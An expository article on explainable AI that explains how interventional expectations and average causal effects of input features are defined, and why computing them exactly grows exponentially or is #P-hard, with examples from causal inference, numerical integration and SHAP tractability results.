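# The cost of computing exact causal effects of input features on a model's output

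## The causal effect of an input feature and how it is defined

A predictive model is a function that takes input features, such as a loan applicant's income, age and past defaults, and returns an output, such as the probability of repayment. When a model is complex and has many features, people can no longer tell from its formula how much any one feature matters. Researchers in explainable AI have therefore developed attribution methods, which give each feature a number for its influence on the output. Some of these methods define influence causally, as the amount the output would change if somebody set the feature to a different value. That amount usually depends on the values of the other features, so the standard definition averages over them, which takes most of the computation.

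Let f be the model and x1, x2, ..., xn its n input features, each of which can take k values. A model evaluation is one run of f on one complete input, and we measure computation by the number of model evaluations.

### Setting a value and observing it

The vocabulary comes from the theory of causation associated with Judea Pearl. In a structural causal model, each variable has a fixed function that computes its value from its direct causes and a noise term, which represents everything the model leaves out. The causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the function for X with the constant x. This removes the arrows into X and leaves every other function unchanged.

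Setting a variable to a value can have very different consequences from observing that it has that value. *Causal Inference Using Tractable Circuits* (Darwiche, 2022) illustrates the difference with a small medical model. In the model, a quarter of patients are naturally resistant to a disease. Of these, 95% have hypertension, and no other patients have it. The treatment goes to 90% of patients with hypertension and 10% of the rest. Treated patients survive only if they are resistant. Untreated patients survive 70% of the time if resistant and 30% if not.

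Darwiche tabulates the probability of every combination of the noise terms and adds the relevant ones to get the survival rates. If a doctor intervened and treated everyone, 25% would survive, and if she treated no one, 40% would, so the treatment does harm. Yet 74% of the patients who took the treatment survive, against 32% of those who did not. The treatment looks good only because it went mostly to people who were resistant anyway.

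The misleading association travels along a back-door path, meaning a path between cause and outcome that begins with an arrow pointing into the cause. Here the path is treatment ← hypertension ← resistance → survival. A set of variables satisfies the back-door criterion, in the definition that Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023) give in *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks*, if it contains no descendant of the cause (nothing the cause affects, directly or indirectly) and blocks every such path. Hypertension on its own does this. The effect of the intervention can then be worked out from observations alone, by the adjustment formula:

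E[Y | do(X = x)] = Σ_z P(z) E[Y | X = x, Z = z]

The formula takes the average outcome at each value z of the blocking variables and weights it by how common z is in the whole population. In Darwiche's model, 23.75% of patients have hypertension. All treated patients with hypertension survive, compared with about 1.6% of treated patients without it. Weighting the two rates gives 0.2375 × 1 + 0.7625 × 0.0164 = 0.25, which matches the survival rate under intervention. The raw 74% comes from weighting the same rates by how common hypertension is in the treated group instead.

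An adjustment set is any set of variables for which this formula gives the right answer. Marginalisation means averaging a quantity over all the values of some variables, weighted by their probabilities.

### The model as a causal system

*Neural Network Attributions* (Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues, 2019) applies these ideas to neural networks by treating the trained network as a structural causal model. Each neuron is a function of the neurons in the layer before. Substituting one layer into the next eliminates the hidden neurons and leaves a graph with an arrow from every input to the output and no arrows between inputs.

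Inputs can be correlated without affecting one another, because the process that produced the data may be a common cause of several of them. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph, for example, tend to be similar, but changing one does not change the next. Intervening on one input cuts its link to the common cause and leaves the distribution of the other inputs unchanged.

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) write this out for three features with a hidden common cause. They point out that the weights are the probabilities P(x2, x3), not conditioned on x1, and that the dependence between x2 and x3 remains because the intervention changes neither of them.

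So the other inputs together form an adjustment set. The formula also gets simpler than in the medical case, since f returns a definite output for a complete input and there is no survival rate to estimate. If S is the set of features that someone sets to the values s, and Z is the set of the remaining m features, then

E[f | do(S = s)] = Σ_z P(z) f(s, z)

Chattopadhyay and colleagues call this quantity the interventional expectation. For continuous features, an integral replaces the sum. As Janzing and colleagues point out, the only causal knowledge it requires is that the inputs cause the output, which is true of any model by construction. Computing it also requires the joint distribution of the m remaining features and the ability to run f. The sum has one term for every combination of those features' values, so the number of terms grows exponentially with m.

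### The average causal effect and its baseline

The average causal effect (ACE) is a difference between interventional expectations. For a binary feature, it is E[f | do(x = 1)] − E[f | do(x = 0)]. A feature with more values needs a baseline to subtract. Reddy and colleagues use the interventional expectation at a chosen reference value. Chattopadhyay and colleagues by default use the average of the interventional expectation over the feature's whole range. They treat every value as equally likely because they assume no knowledge of how an outside agent would set the feature, but they allow a reference value when domain knowledge suggests one.

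The average causal effect (ACE) of a feature value depends on the baseline chosen. Suppose the interventional expectation of a binary feature is 0 at the lower value and 0.60 at the higher. The ACE of the higher value is 0.60 if the lower value is the baseline, and 0.30 if the baseline is the average of the two expectations. Two published effects are comparable only if they share a baseline, and a fixed reference value is simpler to compute with than an average.

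### A three-feature example

Take three binary features and the model f = x1 AND (x2 OR x3), which outputs 1 when x1 is 1 and at least one of the others is 1. Let x2 and x3 agree most of the time:

| x2 | x3 | P(x2, x3) | f when x1 = 1 | f when x1 = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |

With x1 set to 1, the interventional expectation is 0.4 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.60. With x1 set to 0, the output is always 0, so the ACE of x1 is 0.60. The calculation does not use how often x1 equals 1 in the data.

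Computing the interventional expectation requires the joint distribution of x2 and x3, or at least a sample of real inputs drawn from it. Knowing only how often each feature is 1 is not enough. Both x2 and x3 are 1 half the time, so treating them as independent would give the combination (0, 0) a probability of 0.25 and would put the interventional expectation at x1 = 1 at 0.75, which is 0.15 too high. The whole error comes from ignoring that x2 and x3 agree in 80% of cases, so better estimates of their separate frequencies would not reduce it.

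### The effect on a single input

A related effect takes much less computation, only two model evaluations however many features there are. It is the difference in the model's output when x1 is changed in one actual input and everything else stays the same. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, call this difference the model intervention effect for that instance, and define an average version as its mean over a dataset. The output after the change is a counterfactual as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) uses the term: the output that would have followed from a different intervention, given what was actually observed, with all other external factors held fixed.

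In the example, switching x1 from 0 to 1 changes the output by 1 when x2 or x3 is 1, and doesn't change it when both are 0. The figure of 0.60 is the share of inputs for which the effect is 1, not the effect for any single input.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues regard the dependence on the other features as a defect. They illustrate it with the function f = x1 · x2 at the point (5, 1000). The derivative with respect to x1 is 1000 and the derivative with respect to x2 is 5, so a method that measures influence by derivatives ranks x1 far above x2, even though the function is symmetric in the two. They find the same problem in integrated gradients, a popular method that averages derivatives along a straight line from a baseline input to the actual one. For the same function with baseline (2, 2), the attribution of x1 is about 3.5 at (3, 5) and about 51 at (3, 100), although x1 is 3 at both points.

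An effect that varies with the other features is a poor summary of the model in general. But a rejected loan applicant wants to know about her own case, and an average over other people may not describe it well. Averaging can also hide a feature's influence. If f is 1 exactly when x1 and x2 differ, and x2 is 1 half the time, then the interventional expectation is 0.5 whether x1 is 0 or 1. The ACE is therefore zero, although flipping x1 reverses the output for every input.

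The partial dependence plot, a common plot introduced by the statistician Jerome Friedman, connects the single-input effect with the average. *Causal Dependence Plots* (Loftus, Bynum and Hansen, 2023) describes how it is built. Varying one feature across its range in each row of a dataset, while holding the rest of the row fixed, gives one curve of outputs per row. The plot is the average of these curves over all N rows, so its height at a value v is the average of f over the rows with the chosen feature replaced by v. This is the adjustment formula again, with the dataset's frequencies in place of P(z). Each row supplies x2 and x3 together, so the average accounts for the correlation between them. The ACE of a feature is the difference between two heights on its curve.

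### The model's graph and the world's graph

In the causal graph described so far, no input causes another. Real-world features often do affect one another, and a second causal graph describes how. Reddy and colleagues give the example of a network that predicts income from socioeconomic status, education and job role. In the world, status influences education and job role, and education influences job role. In an ordinary network the three are separate inputs, so setting status has only a direct effect on the output, and its indirect effects through education and job role are missing.

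An effect can change sign depending on whether it is computed in the model's own causal graph or the world's. Loftus and colleagues give an example in which school funding F depends on parental income P and averages 2P³, while graduates' starting salary averages F − P². A model that has learned the salary equation exactly outputs f = F − P². In the model's graph, raising P from 0.5 to 1 leaves the distribution of funding unchanged, so the average output falls by 0.75. In the world's graph, the same change raises average funding from 0.25 to 2, so the average output rises by 1. Both results are correct for an intervention on P, but the first is a direct effect and the second is a total effect. Loftus and colleagues prove that partial dependence plots show the direct effect.

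Janzing and colleagues keep the two graphs separate by using two variables for each feature, one for the person's true feature and one for the input the algorithm receives. The two normally match, but someone could enter a different income without changing what the person earns. The true features may cause one another, but intervening on the inputs doesn't change them, so the causal relations among them don't matter for the effect on the output. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) instead joins the graphs, so that causally linked concepts in the world influence the data features, which in turn cause the prediction.

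Much of the literature describes the difference loosely. According to *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), most existing explanation methods assume that features are independent, which is often unrealistic, as with genes whose activity levels depend on one another. The adjustment formula for the model's graph assumes less, because it lets the m remaining features depend on each other in any way and breaks only their connection with the feature being set. The title *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) sums up a long dispute over which graph someone seeking an explanation should use.

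Under either graph, a feature can affect the model's output without affecting the real outcome. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, a model predicts drownings from ice cream sales. Raising the sales figure changes the prediction but does not cause any drownings. Cheng and colleagues prove that the features with a non-zero average effect on the output are exactly the direct causes of the real outcome if the model reproduces the probabilities in the data precisely, nothing relevant is unobserved, no feature is a consequence of the outcome, and the independences in the data match those in the causal graph. Few practical models meet all these conditions. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) reports a related condition for partial dependence plots, which estimate the effect on the real outcome if the other features satisfy the back-door criterion.

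*FADO* (Flaxman, Carr and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature's effect on the real outcome as the expected outcome with the feature set one standard deviation above its mean, minus the expected outcome with it set one standard deviation below. In one of the paper's small test cases, the predictor relies heavily on a feature that is a consequence of the outcome, so manipulating the feature would not change the outcome. In another, a feature affects the outcome only through a second feature that the predictor also receives. The predictor makes little use of the first feature, although manipulating it would change the outcome considerably.

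The interventional expectation of the model's output is Σ_z P(z | do(S = s)) f(s, z), where z runs over the possible combinations of the remaining features in either graph. The choice of graph alters the weights P(z | do(S = s)). In the model's own graph they equal P(z), while in the world's graph they vary with s because the intervention changes some of the remaining features.

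## Why direct summation grows exponentially

### Counting the terms

In the three-feature example, setting x1 left two binary features to average over, so the table had four rows. Another binary feature would double the table, because each row could occur with the new feature at 0 or at 1. In general, m features with k values each have k^m combinations, and the sum Σ_z P(z) f(s, z) has one term for each. If the features have different numbers of values, the number of combinations is the product of those numbers.

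Setting one input of a model with 20 binary inputs leaves 19 others, so a single interventional expectation takes 2^19 = 524,288 model evaluations. A computer that runs a small model a million times a second needs about half a second to do this. With 40 remaining inputs it needs about 13 days, and with 60 it needs more than 36,000 years. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 binary inputs, so setting one pixel leaves 783 and requires 2^783, or about 5 × 10^235, evaluations. Faster hardware helps very little, since a machine a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more binary inputs in the same time.

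The number of model evaluations needed to explain every feature is not much larger than the number needed to explain one. An ACE with a fixed reference value requires two interventional expectations, or 2k^(n−1) evaluations. If the baseline is instead the average over the feature's whole range, the ACE requires all k expectations, so the model must run once on each of its k^n possible inputs. The stored outputs are then enough to compute the ACE of every other feature without running the model again.

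Reddy and colleagues correctly write that the cost of the averaging step "grows exponentially with the number of features" averaged over, especially when the features are continuous. Shortly afterwards, they put the cost at roughly O(n^k), meaning n^k up to a constant factor, for n features with k values each. This swaps the base and the exponent. For any fixed k, n^k is a polynomial in n, which contradicts exponential growth. For 20 binary features, it gives 20², or 400, although there are 1,048,576 combinations. The correct order is k^n, or exactly k^m for one interventional expectation.

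The slip matters to anyone comparing methods by their stated complexity. Reddy and colleagues state that their proposed approximation has O(n²) complexity, so by their own formula it would require no less computation than the exact sum for binary features. The slip probably didn't affect their experiments, which compute true effects with the adjustment formula on datasets of at most 11 features. One of these, a lung cancer dataset, has seven binary inputs and therefore only 64 terms per expectation.

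Direct summation adds k^m terms, but a different procedure may compute the same effect with less work. Darwiche, who calls back-door formulas "exponential sums", gives a family of causal graphs in which the only available adjustment set has n − 1 variables. The back-door sum is exponential in n, but an arithmetic circuit (a fixed network of additions and multiplications) whose size grows only as n² computes the same effect. Counting terms cannot establish whether a shortcut exists for every model.

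### Continuous features

For continuous features, an integral replaces the sum, and a computer has to approximate it. The direct way is to choose k evenly spaced points for each feature and evaluate the model at every combination, which again takes k^m evaluations. With 10 points per feature and 10 features to average over, that is 10^10 evaluations. Using fewer points per feature does not make this method practical when there are many features. *Approximation methods for piecewise deterministic Markov processes and their costs* (2017) gives the example of 1,024 variables, where even two points per variable make 2^1024 combinations.

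A smooth function needs fewer grid points than a jagged one for the same accuracy. Suppose each feature is uniform between 0 and 1. The midpoint rule divides each axis into k cells of width 1/k and evaluates f at the middle of each. If f is linear within a cell, the errors on either side of the midpoint cancel. Any remaining error comes from the curvature of f and shrinks with the square of the cell width, which makes the rule second-order. If no second derivative exceeds 1 in size, the error on one axis is at most 1/(24k²), and the total error across all m axes is at most m/(24k²).

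The grid uses N = k^m points, so k = N^(1/m) and the error is of order N^(−2/m). Using 100 times as many evaluations reduces the error by a factor of 10,000 with one feature, but by a factor of only 2.5 with ten. To make the error 100 times smaller, the grid must be ten times finer on every axis, which for ten features takes 10^10 times as many evaluations.

No arrangement of points can improve on the second-order grid's rate for all functions with bounded first and second derivatives. The standard setting is the class of functions on the m-dimensional unit cube whose partial derivatives up to order r never exceed 1 in size. In 1959 Nikolai Bakhvalov proved that the smallest number of evaluations that guarantees an error of at most ε for every function in this class lies between two constant multiples of ε^(−m/r). For r = 2, this is the grid's rate.

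Bakhvalov's constants depend on m, and the best known value of the lower one was exponentially small in m. His theorem therefore describes what happens when the number of features is fixed and the error goes to zero, but it leaves open the case that matters here, where the error is fixed and the number of features grows. For that case, *The Curse of Dimensionality for Numerical Integration of Smooth Functions* (Hinrichs, Novak and colleagues, 2012) proved that the number of evaluations is at least proportional to m^(m/(2r+3)), which grows faster than any exponential with a fixed base.

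Their proof constructs a "fooling function". If an algorithm evaluates f at N points, the fooling function is a smooth function that is 0 at those points and rises to a constant positive value everywhere outside small balls around them. The algorithm gets only zeros from this function and from its negative, so it must return the same answer for both. For at least one of the two, its error is at least as large as the integral of the fooling function. That integral stays large unless the balls fill most of the cube, and balls in many dimensions have very little volume. A ball of radius 1/2 fills 79% of the unit square, 0.25% of the unit cube in ten dimensions and about 0.000002% in twenty. Covering the cube therefore takes an enormous number of points.

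The argument covers algorithms that choose each new point based on earlier outputs and combine the outputs in any way. Hinrichs, Novak and colleagues (2016), in *Product rules are optimal for numerical integration in classical smoothness spaces*, then closed most of the remaining gap by showing that the smallest achievable error is of order m·N^(−r/m), up to constants that depend only on r, and that suitable grids achieve it. For r = 2, no deterministic method improves on the rate of the second-order grid.

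Their lower bound also has explicit constants, so we can calculate it for specific cases. The table gives the bound for r = 2 and an error of at most 0.01, next to the number of evaluations the midpoint rule needs to guarantee the same accuracy.

| Features averaged over | Minimum for any deterministic method | Midpoint grid |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91 | 2.8 × 10^8 |
| 20 | 6.6 × 10^7 | 10^20 |
| 100 | 1.5 × 10^79 | 1.7 × 10^132 |

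Even the proven minimum amount of computation is infeasible for a hundred features, but for ten features it is so low that a method needing far less computation than the grid could exist.

These are worst-case results, and a particular trained model may be much easier to average than the hardest function in its class. *The Curse of Dimensionality for Numerical Integration of Smooth Functions II* (Hinrichs, Novak and colleagues, 2013) shows how smooth a function must be to avoid exponential growth. Let L be the largest amount that f can change per unit of distance. If only L and the size of f are restricted, the number of evaluations needed grows exponentially unless L shrinks faster than 1/√m as features are added. The diagonal of the cube has length √m, so a function that meets this condition is almost constant over the cube, and for large m one evaluation at the centre is enough. Limits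 on higher derivatives are more useful. If f has derivatives of every order, and none exceeds 1 in any direction, the number of evaluations needed no longer grows exponentially in m.

The lower bounds do not depend much on the domain being a cube, which matters because real features rarely fill one evenly. The 2016 bound holds for any open region of volume 1, and *The curse of dimensionality for numerical integration on general domains* (2018) extends the exact conditions on smoothness to a family of ball-shaped regions. The restriction to deterministic methods matters far more, because the error of random sampling shrinks at a rate that does not depend on m.

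### Text

For a language model, each position in the input is a feature and its possible values are the tokens (words or fragments of words) in the vocabulary, so k is the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 10 free positions, there are (10^5)^10 = 10^50 possible inputs. Nearly all of them are gibberish with a probability close to zero, but a direct sum still has a term for each.

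Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) found a way to average over tokens with a manageable amount of computation in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*. They wanted to measure how much one token contributes to a classifier's prediction, for example whether a film review is positive. The usual method at the time replaced the token with a blank padding marker and recorded the change in the prediction. The resulting sentence is unlike anything in the training data, which can distort the prediction. In one of their examples, a classifier gives "It's also, clearly, great fun" a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with padding lowers this to 0.890, although the comma expresses no opinion.

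Kim and colleagues instead average the classifier's output over plausible replacements for the token. They hide the token and use BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, to assign a probability to each of the 30,522 entries in its vocabulary. Then they run the classifier with each candidate in the sentence and weight the outputs by those probabilities. In the example, replacing the comma with "a" gives an output of 0.977 and has a weight of 0.009, while "not" gives 0.457 and has a weight of 0.002. The token's score is the difference in log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p)) between the original prediction and the weighted average.

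In film reviews where human annotators had labelled each word's sentiment, neutral words scored 0.053 on average with this method and 0.175 with the padding method. Lower is better because a neutral word should contribute little.

The sum has 30,522 terms, and most of them are negligible. When Kim and colleagues skipped every candidate with a probability below 0.00001, an average of 791 terms remained, and the scores correlated at 0.9999 with those from the full sum. With a threshold of 0.001, 33 terms remained and the correlation was still 0.993.

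Input marginalisation avoids exponential growth because it averages over only the token of interest and keeps all the others fixed. Its m is therefore 1, whereas m is n − 1 for the interventional expectation of a single feature. Like the single-input effect, the result describes one token in one sentence, and it cannot replace an ACE. The number of terms also grows exponentially again as more positions are averaged over. Kim and colleagues extend the method to the joint contribution of two tokens with a double sum, which has about 932 million terms without truncation. Truncation reduces k but not m, so if ten positions each kept 791 candidates, there would still be about 10^29 combinations.

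### Computing the sum and estimating it from records

So far the only obstacle has been computing time. Anyone who can run f can evaluate it for every term, including terms for combinations of features that no real person has. Only the weights P(z) have to come from data.

The adjustment formula is harder to use for a medical treatment, because there is no function f to run. An analyst has to estimate each conditional average E[Y | X = x, Z = z] from the records of patients who had that treatment and those values of the covariates (the variables in the adjustment set). In Darwiche's model the only covariate is hypertension, so there are two kinds of patient. Even the smallest group, untreated patients with hypertension, would have about 240 of 10,000 records.

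With 20 binary covariates there are 1,048,576 kinds of patient, or cells. Ten thousand records can occupy at most 10,000 of them, so more than 99% are empty, and more computation can't supply the missing data.

If the analyst also estimates P(z) from the records, empty cells get a weight of zero and drop out of the sum. The estimate breaks down in occupied cells that lack either treated or untreated patients, because the formula needs the average outcome both with and without the treatment. A cell with only one patient always has this problem, and if all cells were equally likely, about 99% of patients would be alone in theirs. Real covariates are correlated, so actual records cluster in fewer cells, but adding covariates splits the clusters until most patients are alone again.

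More records help only if each kind of patient sometimes gets the treatment and sometimes does not, a condition statisticians call overlap. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) defines it through the propensity score, the probability of treatment given the covariates, which must lie strictly between 0 and 1 for every kind of patient. Where the score is exactly 0 or 1, one of the two averages cannot be computed from any dataset, however large. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), it is philosophically difficult even to think about the outcome such a patient would have had under the other treatment. Someone who can run f can evaluate the sum without overlap, since f returns an output for any combination.

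Reliable estimation usually requires a stronger condition, strict overlap, under which the propensity score stays between η and 1 − η for some fixed η > 0. Scores close to 0 or 1 make the variance of the estimate very large, because the score appears in a denominator. Darwiche's model satisfies strict overlap with η = 0.1, because 90% of patients with hypertension and 10% of the rest receive the treatment.

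Adjusting for more covariates usually makes it more plausible that the analyst has blocked every back-door path. D'Amour and colleagues point out that it also makes overlap less plausible, because treatment becomes easier to predict as more is known about a patient. Under strict overlap, no classifier can predict treatment from the covariates with an accuracy above 1 − η. If a hospital's records allow 95% accuracy, strict overlap with η = 0.1 is false.

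Their main theorem shows how demanding strict overlap becomes with many covariates. Under this condition, the covariate means of the treated and untreated groups differ by at most a constant times √(V/m), on average over all m covariates. Here V is the largest variance within a group of any weighted combination of the covariates whose squared weights sum to 1. For independent covariates with a standard deviation of 1, V is 1. If half the patients receive the treatment and η is 0.1, the constant is about 2.7, so the average difference can be at most 0.6 standard deviations with 20 covariates, 0.27 with 100 and 0.027 with 10,000. With thousands of independent covariates, the two groups must therefore have almost identical means on average, much as they would in a randomised trial. This limit applies to the whole population, so collecting more records does not loosen it.

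The limit does not tighten in this way if the covariates are so strongly correlated that a few underlying factors account for most of their variation, because V then grows in proportion to m. D'Amour and colleagues also note that strict overlap is more plausible if the treatment depends on the covariates only through a simple summary, such as a handful of them, because overlap in the summary then guarantees overlap in the full set.

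## The view that no general shortcut exists

A sum with exponentially many terms can sometimes be computed quickly. If a model is linear, its average over m features equals its output when each of those features is set to its own average, so one evaluation replaces 2^m. But nobody has found a procedure that computes the average for every model in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, and there is strong evidence from complexity theory that none exists.

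The lower bounds of Hinrichs and colleagues apply to methods that learn about f only by evaluating it, so they leave open whether a general shortcut exists. Someone who has the model can also read its weights, and in the linear case the weights make it possible to skip almost the whole sum.

### Counting the solutions of a formula

Hardness proofs compare a problem with others that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. The standard one is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula such as (a OR b) AND (NOT a OR c) is true for some assignment of 0 (false) or 1 (true) to its variables. Satisfiability is NP-complete. Checking a proposed solution is quick, but no known polynomial-time method always finds one or shows that there is none. Such a method would also make it possible to solve thousands of other problems in polynomial time, which nobody yet knows how to do.

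Counting the satisfying assignments is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, since anyone who knows the count also knows whether it is zero. The class #P ("sharp P"), which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1979, consists of problems that ask for the number of solutions when each solution is quick to check. A problem is #P-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in #P. Counting can be hard even when deciding is trivial. For example, if every clause is an OR of two unnegated variables, setting all the variables to 1 satisfies the formula, but counting its satisfying assignments is still #P-hard.

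To connect this with causal effects, take any formula φ over the features x2, ..., xn and let the model be f = x1 · φ(x2, ..., xn). Let the features be independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. Once x1 is set to 1, the model outputs 1 for each satisfying assignment and 0 for every other, and all 2^(n−1) assignments have the same probability. So

E[f | do(x1 = 1)] × 2^(n−1) = number of satisfying assignments of φ

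A polynomial-time method for the interventional expectation would therefore count solutions in polynomial time.

The argument needs f to be a small model that is quick to write down, and a small neural network will do. Suppose φ is a set of clauses joined by AND, and write ReLU(t) for the larger of t and 0, the usual activation function in modern networks. One hidden neuron per clause outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. For (a OR b) this neuron is ReLU(1 − a − b), and for (NOT a OR c) it is ReLU(a − c). The output neuron subtracts them all from x1:

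f = ReLU(x1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) − ReLU(a − c))

A formula with 100 clauses needs 101 neurons.

In the example, n is 4. If a is 0, b must be 1 and c is free, which gives two solutions. If a is 1, c must be 1 and b is free, which gives two more. Four of the eight assignments satisfy the formula, so the interventional expectation is 0.5. The output is always 0 when x1 is set to 0, so the ACE of x1 equals that expectation. Computing an ACE is therefore #P-hard too.

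The distribution is about as simple as possible, so the difficulty comes entirely from the model. Requiring that raising a feature never lowers the output does not remove the difficulty, because formulas without negation give models with this property, and counting their solutions is #P-hard.

### Approximation with a guaranteed relative error

Approximating the effect to within a guaranteed relative error is also NP-hard. Suppose a method always returned an estimate within 50% of the true value. If φ has no satisfying assignment, the true value is 0, so the estimate must be 0. Otherwise, both are positive. The method would therefore decide satisfiability, and the same reasoning applies to any relative error below 100%. Random choices don't help much. A method that met the guarantee 99% of the time would decide satisfiability with the same reliability, and few researchers believe that an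 efficient method can do that.

The argument does not extend to additive error. With 60 features besides x1 and a single satisfying assignment, the interventional expectation is about 10^−18, so a method allowed an error of 0.01 can return 0 whether or not that assignment exists. Meeting an additive guarantee becomes #P-hard only when the permitted error is exponentially small, below half of 2^−(n−1), because rounding to the nearest possible value then gives the exact count.

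The zero test also does not apply to some models for which the exact problem is #P-hard. If φ is an OR of conditions, each an AND of variables or their negations, it is easy to check whether φ has a solution. In 1983 Richard Karp and Michael Luby gave an efficient randomised method for estimating the number of solutions of such formulas to within any chosen relative error.

### SHAP explanations and the average output

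Few people train a network to encode a formula, so it matters whether the average output is also hard to compute for the models people do train. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2021) answers this for several common types of model. SHAP is a widely used attribution method based on the Shapley value from game theory. It scores every coalition, meaning every subset of features held at their values in the input being explained, by the model's expected output given those values. A feature's SHAP score is the average change in that expectation when the feature joins the coalition, taken over all orders in which the features could join.

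Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that if the features are independent, computing SHAP scores is exactly as hard as computing the model's average output E[f], up to polynomial factors. One direction of the proof, getting E[f] from the scores, is easy. The scores of all features add up to f(x) − E[f], so subtracting their total from f(x) gives E[f].

The other direction is surprising, since SHAP involves 2^n coalitions and the value of each is itself a long sum. Take binary features, let the input being explained have a 1 everywhere, and let p_i be the probability that feature i is 1. Let v_j be the total value of all coalitions with j members. Totals of this sort, computed once with the feature of interest set to 1 and once with it set to 0, are all that its score requires. Now pick a number z > 0 and replace every p_i with (p_i + z)/(1 + z). If E_z[f] is the average output under the new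 probabilities, then

(1 + z)^n E_z[f] = v_0 + v_1 z + v_2 z² + ... + v_n z^n

The right-hand side is a polynomial in z with n + 1 unknown coefficients. Computing the average output for n + 1 different values of z gives n + 1 linear equations, which can be solved in about n³ steps. For f = x1 AND x2 with both probabilities at 0.5, the left-hand side is (0.5 + z)², or 0.25 + z + z². The constant term, 0.25, is the average output. The coefficient of z, 1, is the sum of two coalition values of 0.5, and the coefficient of z², also 1, is the output when both features are 1.

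The result also holds for interventional expectations. When features are independent, setting one to a value has the same effect on the average as giving that value a probability of 1. Conversely, E[f] is the weighted average of one feature's interventional expectations. So for any given type of model, the three tasks are either all easy or all hard.

Exact computation is easy for linear regression and decision trees. Van den Broeck and colleagues classify it as hard for neural networks with sigmoid (S-shaped) activation functions, naive Bayes classifiers and, more surprisingly, logistic regression.

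### Why logistic regression is hard to average

The shortcut for linear models fails for logistic regression, one of the simplest models in use. Logistic regression computes a weighted sum t of the features and outputs σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). The shortcut fails because the average of σ(t) generally differs from σ of the average t. For example, if t is equally likely to be 0 or 4, the average of σ(t) is 0.74, but σ of the average is 0.88.

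That rules out only one shortcut. To rule out all of them, Van den Broeck and colleagues use the number partitioning problem, which is to count the subsets of a list of whole numbers that sum to exactly half the list's total. This problem is #P-hard. For the list 1, 2, 3, the total is 6 and the count is 2, because {3} and {1, 2} both sum to 3.

The proof turns the list into a logistic regression with one binary feature per number, where a 1 puts the number in the subset. Multiply the numbers by 10 to get weights of 10, 20 and 30, and add a constant of −35. Subsets that sum to 4 or more then have t of at least 5 and an output close to 1. Those that sum to 3 or less have t of at most −5 and an output close to 0. Pair each subset with the numbers it leaves out. Normally exactly one of the two sums to more than 3, so their outputs add up to about 1. If both sum to 3, their outputs add up to about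 0. Each solution therefore lowers the average output by a known amount:

E[f] ≈ 1/2 − (number of solutions)/2^(n+1)

For the list 1, 2, 3, the average output is 0.376, which gives a count of 1.99 solutions, or 2 after rounding. A multiplier that grows in proportion to n keeps the rounding correct for longer lists.

The theorem therefore concerns very fine distinctions. With 60 numbers, having two solutions instead of none lowers the average output from 0.5 by about 10^−18. That difference is too small to matter to anyone who wants to know how a logistic regression behaves.

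The construction also relies on enormous weights. Number partitioning is easy when the numbers are small, because a computer can keep a table of how many subsets reach each possible sum. The same method works for logistic regression with independent features. With 100 binary features and weights between −10 and 10, rounded to three decimal places, the weighted sum can take at most about a million values. A computer can add one feature at a time and find the probability of each value in about 100 million steps, then use these probabilities to calculate the exact average output of the rounded model. Hard instances need weights with dozens of significant digits, which is more precision than any dataset could justify. The hardness of the network built from a logical formula doesn't depend on large weights, since all its connection weights are 1 or −1.

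### Dependent features and datasets

Real features are rarely independent. Van den Broeck and colleagues show that computing SHAP scores becomes hard under almost the mildest form of dependence, in which one feature, x0, influences all the others, which are otherwise unrelated. Even for a model that simply outputs x0, it is NP-hard to decide whether the SHAP score of x0 exceeds a given threshold. The value of a coalition without x0 is the probability that x0 is 1 given the coalition's features. This probability is a logistic function of which features are in the coalition, which again allows a reduction from number partitioning.

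This difficulty comes from observing features rather than setting them. Setting the other inputs of the same model leaves the distribution of x0 unchanged, so every interventional expectation is either P(x0 = 1) or, if x0 itself is set, the value it is set to.

The contrast is sharper when a dataset of N rows, each with probability 1/N, replaces the distribution. Computing the average output then takes only N evaluations for any model, but computing SHAP scores is #P-hard, again even for a model that outputs a single feature. A coalition's value is the average output over the rows that match the explained input on the coalition's features, so the score depends on which rows match for each of the 2^n coalitions. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that computing the scores is equivalent to a known #P-hard problem. In its simplest form, that problem is to count the ways of choosing some rows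 and some columns of a table of 0s and 1s so that every chosen row has a 1 in every chosen column.

They apply the result to TreeSHAP, a popular algorithm whose developers claimed that it computes exact SHAP scores for decision trees in polynomial time. Their counterexample uses a dataset with six rows: (0, 0) twice, (0, 1) once, (1, 0) once and (1, 1) twice. Given x2 = 0, the correct expected output is 2/3 · f(0, 0) + 1/3 · f(1, 0), because two of the three rows with x2 = 0 have x1 = 0. TreeSHAP instead gives each output a weight of 1/2, which in this small case happens to be correct for the interventional expectation E[f | do(x2 = 0)]. Since the exact problem is #P-hard, no repair could make the algorithm both correct and fast for all trees, unless #P problems can be solved in polynomial time.

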